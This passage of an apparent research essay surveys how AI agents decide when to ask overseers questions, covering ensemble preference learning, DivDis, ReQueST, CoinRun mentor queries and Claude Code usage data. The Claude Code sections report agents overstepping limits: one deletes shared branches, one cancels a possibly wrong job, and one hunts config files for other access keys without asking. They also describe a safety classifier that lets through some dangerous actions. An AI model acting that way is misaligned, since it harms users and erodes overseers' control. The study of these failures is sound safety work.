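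The theory behind PEPO uses coverage to describe the pull towards poorly understood answers. Suppose the goal is to do as well as a policy that always gives one particular answer. If that answer makes up a tenth of the data, the policy's coverage number is 10, and if it makes up a millionth, the number is a million. PEPO's error bound grows with the square root of this number and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The bound for DPO uses the largest coverage number of any possible policy, because DPO may end up favouring the answer it has the least data on.

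The theorem holds for a finite list of prompts and answers, and it requires a larger ensemble than anyone is likely to train. With 100 prompts, 100 possible answers and 95 per cent confidence, the ensemble needs 59 members. Barla and colleagues used two or three members in their experiments and combined them with a faster, approximate method, so the guarantee doesn't cover the language models they trained.

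The results still followed the predicted pattern. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76 per cent of comparisons with Llama-3-8B and 87 per cent with Mistral-7B, while the better of two rival methods won 71 and 83 per cent. Adding members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member then had less data to learn from.

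Since the ensemble members learn from different preferences, their disagreement can reveal errors caused by too few examples, but not errors they all share, such as overrating long answers because raters generally do.

Barla and colleagues did not plot disagreement against training time, so we can only infer from DPO's decline that it grows under pressure. Disagreement slows their method down. In the exact version, one member proposes an answer, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on the probabilities the other members assign to it. If the members' probabilities overlap by a half, the system needs two proposals on average, and if they overlap by a hundredth, it needs a hundred. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after a set number of rejected proposals, but they leave that for future work.

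## Experiments and field records of agents that ask

In the greenhouse, one answer about flavour settled every dose. An agent could therefore search hard and still ask few questions if its hypotheses differ about what matters and its overseer answers carefully. Researchers have tested both conditions, and neither is safe to assume.

### Choosing what to ask

In a modern counterpart to the tank story, researchers can count the labels needed to rule out the wrong concept. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) altered a set of bird photographs so that every waterbird in the training data appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. A classifier can then classify every training picture correctly using only the background.

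Their method, DivDis, first trains a network with two outputs, which act as two plausible hypotheses. Both outputs have to label the training pictures correctly. The network is also given a second set of pictures without labels, including waterbirds on land, and the training makes the two outputs' answers on that set as unrelated as possible. Rewarding plain disagreement wouldn't work, because one output could reverse the other's answers while relying on the same feature. DivDis then requests labels for the pictures where the outputs differ most, and keeps the output that gets more of them right.

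DivDis normally uses 16 labels. In principle, one correct label on a disputed picture is enough to choose between two hypotheses, and one was enough on a task that paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks. On tasks like the altered bird pictures, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two methods that retrained a classifier with 128 labels.

The advantage disappeared when the hypotheses came from an ordinary ensemble. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the kind of picture each system handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. DivDis reached 82 per cent. Two networks trained separately in the usual way reached 35 per cent, and only 36 per cent when they could ask for labels too. Such networks tend to settle on the simplest feature that works, so both had probably learned the background, and labels can't show which of two hypotheses is better when both are wrong in the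 same way.

So an agent with an ordinary ensemble may ask few questions only because it has considered too few hypotheses. DivDis can fix this if somebody supplies unlabelled examples in which the bird doesn't match its usual background. For a planning agent, the equivalent examples would be the plans its search finds, which keep changing as the search gets stronger. Lee and colleagues didn't test that case. DivDis also did badly on a standard set of celebrity portraits, with 55 per cent accuracy on the worst-handled group. The best rival reached 81 per cent, but it needed extra labels to tune its settings and fell to 41 per cent without them.

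Language reward models seem to have the same weakness as the ordinary bird classifiers. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started with 92,858 pairs of summaries that people had already compared, and gave a reward model the human judgments for only 4,096 of them. To choose each pair, the system drew 16 at random and picked the most promising. One rule picked the pair on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. Another picked the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to 50-50, and a third followed the preferences of a randomly chosen ensemble member.

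None of these rules led to significantly better predictions than picking pairs at random. A good rule would have been useful because collecting answers is slow. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, 4,096 answers take one person more than eight weeks of full-time work.

To find out why the rules had failed, they trained a model on all the human answers and calculated the ensemble's error on each pair by treating that model's predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. The pairs may also have all been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done much better than chance. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule with reward models for simulated robots and Atari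 games, and it reduced the number of questions needed in about three-quarters of the tasks.

Gleave and Irving's experiment also used ordinary summaries, which no search had selected for high scores. In the experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, disagreement became informative only after a search had increased it. Gleave and Irving's result therefore doesn't settle whether a rule that fails on a random pool would also fail on inputs selected by an optimizer.

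Newer systems still choose questions by ensemble uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a design that leaves the language model unchanged, trains several small reward networks on top of it, and uses the standard deviation of their scores to measure uncertainty. This takes little compute, but the networks' scores can't differ over anything that the language model's summary of an answer leaves out.

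### Asking about invented plans

A planning agent can invent disputed cases instead of waiting for them to come up. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a system that does this. It learns from random exploration how its environment responds to actions. It then generates hypothetical sequences of behaviour and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

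In each round, ReQueST asks about four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which an ensemble of four reward networks disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- behaviour least like anything the user has labelled so far

In the clearest test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap in the upper right. During testing it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask only about what they had done in training failed 75 per cent of the time.

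The first questions about high-reward behaviour show the extrapolation problem on a small scale. The example data contained neutral positions in the lower left and good ones farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated this trend, so the positions it scored highest lay beyond the goal, in the far corner of the map. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more questions the highest-scoring positions were inside the goal. The answers corrected the reward model faster than the search could find new errors, which was easy on a map with fixed edges.

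The questions about disagreement fell along the borders of the goal and the trap, where they helped determine the exact shapes of both. The reward model on this map was less accurate without them. Leaving out any one of the other three kinds of question made no difference, so the remaining questions must have corrected the mistake in the far corner too.

In a car-racing game, the most valuable questions were instead about behaviour the reward model predicted would be bad, because the data otherwise contained little dangerous driving. Reddy and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful where the system can estimate its uncertainty accurately, as it could on the map and in a digit-recognition task.

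When testing resembled training, inventing questions had little benefit, and ReQueST did about as well as simpler methods or worse on the map and the digits. Its advantage came in situations that its ordinary experience didn't cover, which are the ones that matter for the claim about optimization pressure.

The users in these experiments were all programs that answered using the true reward, so fatigue and misread questions never affected the labels. A round of questions required four labels on the map but 200 in the racing game, because each imagined drive was 50 steps long. A person might also have been unable to answer some of the questions. When the researchers left the search unrestricted in the racing game, it produced incomprehensible sequences of images, and they had to limit it to drives that could follow from a real starting position. Any agent that asks about extreme plans may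 face the same problem, since the plans on which its hypotheses differ most may also be the ones its overseer is least able to judge.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent also has to ask its question in time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward of 10 by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were both plausible goals. Agents trained this way learn to go right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often ran or jumped past it.

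The researchers gave the agent a mentor, a second agent trained on the test levels, which chose the next action whenever the first agent asked for help. They tried five rules that made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, and two that made it ask when the scene looked unusual compared with training. By changing each rule's threshold, they could make the agent ask on any given share of steps and compare the rules at the same rate of asking. They tested every setting on 1,000 levels.

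Help improved the results under every rule, even when the agent asked very rarely. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, worked much better than the five rules based on uncertain actions and about as well as the two based on unusual scenes.

The agent that asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take did so mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was the only important difference from training. An agent that asked at random spread its questions over the whole level, so the mentor could steer it to the coin in time.

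Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels to see how much better a rule could be. Designers couldn't normally do this, because they don't know what an agent will encounter. Both rules did far better than asking at random. One received the image on the screen and asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the scene. It asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without, and had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin.

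This agent had a single learned policy rather than several value hypotheses, so it was uncertain about what to do next, not about what people want. Adding hypotheses would have helped only if some of them included the coin. Otherwise they would all have favoured going right, with no disagreement to prompt a question. Random questions don't depend on what the agent has noticed, which may be why they worked so well here. This independence also explains why occasional random queries are useful to the theoretical agent of Plaut and colleagues. Random asking would be a much weaker safeguard where a single wrong step did lasting damage.

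### A coding agent in daily use

The most detailed record for agents in real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes and runs software, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

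Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped working and turned to the user. These were the most common:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

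Choices between approaches and vague requests, which together make up 48 per cent, come closest to disagreement among value hypotheses. Even these needn't be about values. An agent may offer two ways to store data because it can't tell which will be faster, although it knows the user wants speed. None of the categories isolates disagreement among value hypotheses, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have measured it.

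Task complexity also differs from optimization pressure. A complex task leaves more details undecided, so even an agent that adopts the first workable plan has more to ask about. A simple task can require an enormous search, such as finding the fastest possible version of one short program. We would expect the doubling if the claim were true, but the undecided details are a simpler explanation. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

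Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This appears to contradict the idea that stronger agents inevitably need more help. But an intervention isn't the same as a query, and the staff may have learned to give clearer instructions.

Mistakes in software can also usually be undone. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. An agent that can undo its mistakes can guess with less risk, and the theorems show that allowing even a few mistakes sharply reduces the number of queries. An agent that runs a hospital or a power grid would have to ask more often to be equally safe.

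In some recorded failures, the agent asked too few questions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, based on Anthropic's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

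Each request had a second plausible reading under which the agent's plan was harmful, so both plans were disputed, but the agent acted anyway. It may never have considered the second reading, or it may have considered it and thought it unlikely. The log entries don't show which happened. The agent would need more hypotheses if it missed the reading, or a more cautious decision rule if it dismissed it.

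In a third example from Anthropic, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. It searched configuration files for other access keys without asking for permission, and those keys might have been meant for a different task. An agent can overstep its scope by misunderstanding a limit or by ignoring one it understands, and only a misunderstanding could show up as disagreement among its value hypotheses.

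### When many questions make the answers careless

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, whether or not it had doubts. These prompts show what happens when an overseer has to answer many questions.

Many users stop answering an agent's requests for approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 per cent by the 750th session. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise software, but it protects less against a plan that does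 its damage in one step.

Users who still answer nearly always say yes. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and later 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. But users rejected 39 per cent of whole plans. Plans may give them more to object to, but people probably also think harder about a rare question than about the fortieth request to run a routine command.

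An experiment described in the later announcement tested whether people notice when they should say no. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

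These rates would make the overseer's approval nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a command is dangerous, so it asks. If people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, a yes lowers the chance of danger only to 9.0 per cent. Late in a long session, when people approve about 95 per cent of dangerous commands, a yes lowers it only to 9.8 per cent. (This is a rough calculation, because the 97 per cent comes from all prompts in real use and the other figures from the experiment.)

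If the overseer carelessly approves a dangerous command, an agent that takes the answer at face value and learns by elimination discards the hypotheses under which the command is dangerous, including the true one. Its remaining hypotheses may then agree that similar commands are fine, so it won't ask about them again. Asking too many questions can therefore leave the agent worse off than if it had learned nothing, by replacing a disagreement that would have protected people with a shared error.

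The experiment's results may not hold for other overseers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files might be more careful. The decline over a session may not be due entirely to fatigue, since people who click through prompts quickly also reach the 50th prompt sooner. And Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its own product. But Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests for approval won't produce safe behaviour.

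Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have run in "auto mode", in which a second model answers most of the prompts. This model, a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks any that it labels dangerous or unauthorized. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers had seen, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Willison pointed out that the remaining 11 per cent would still have gone through. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

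Auto mode resembles Christiano's suggestion in the 2016 debate that a capable system could predict what a person would say instead of asking. The planted commands are an easy test of this, because nearly everyone who read them carefully would have refused them. Harder cases come from a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. An earlier version of the classifier let 17 per cent of these through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history.
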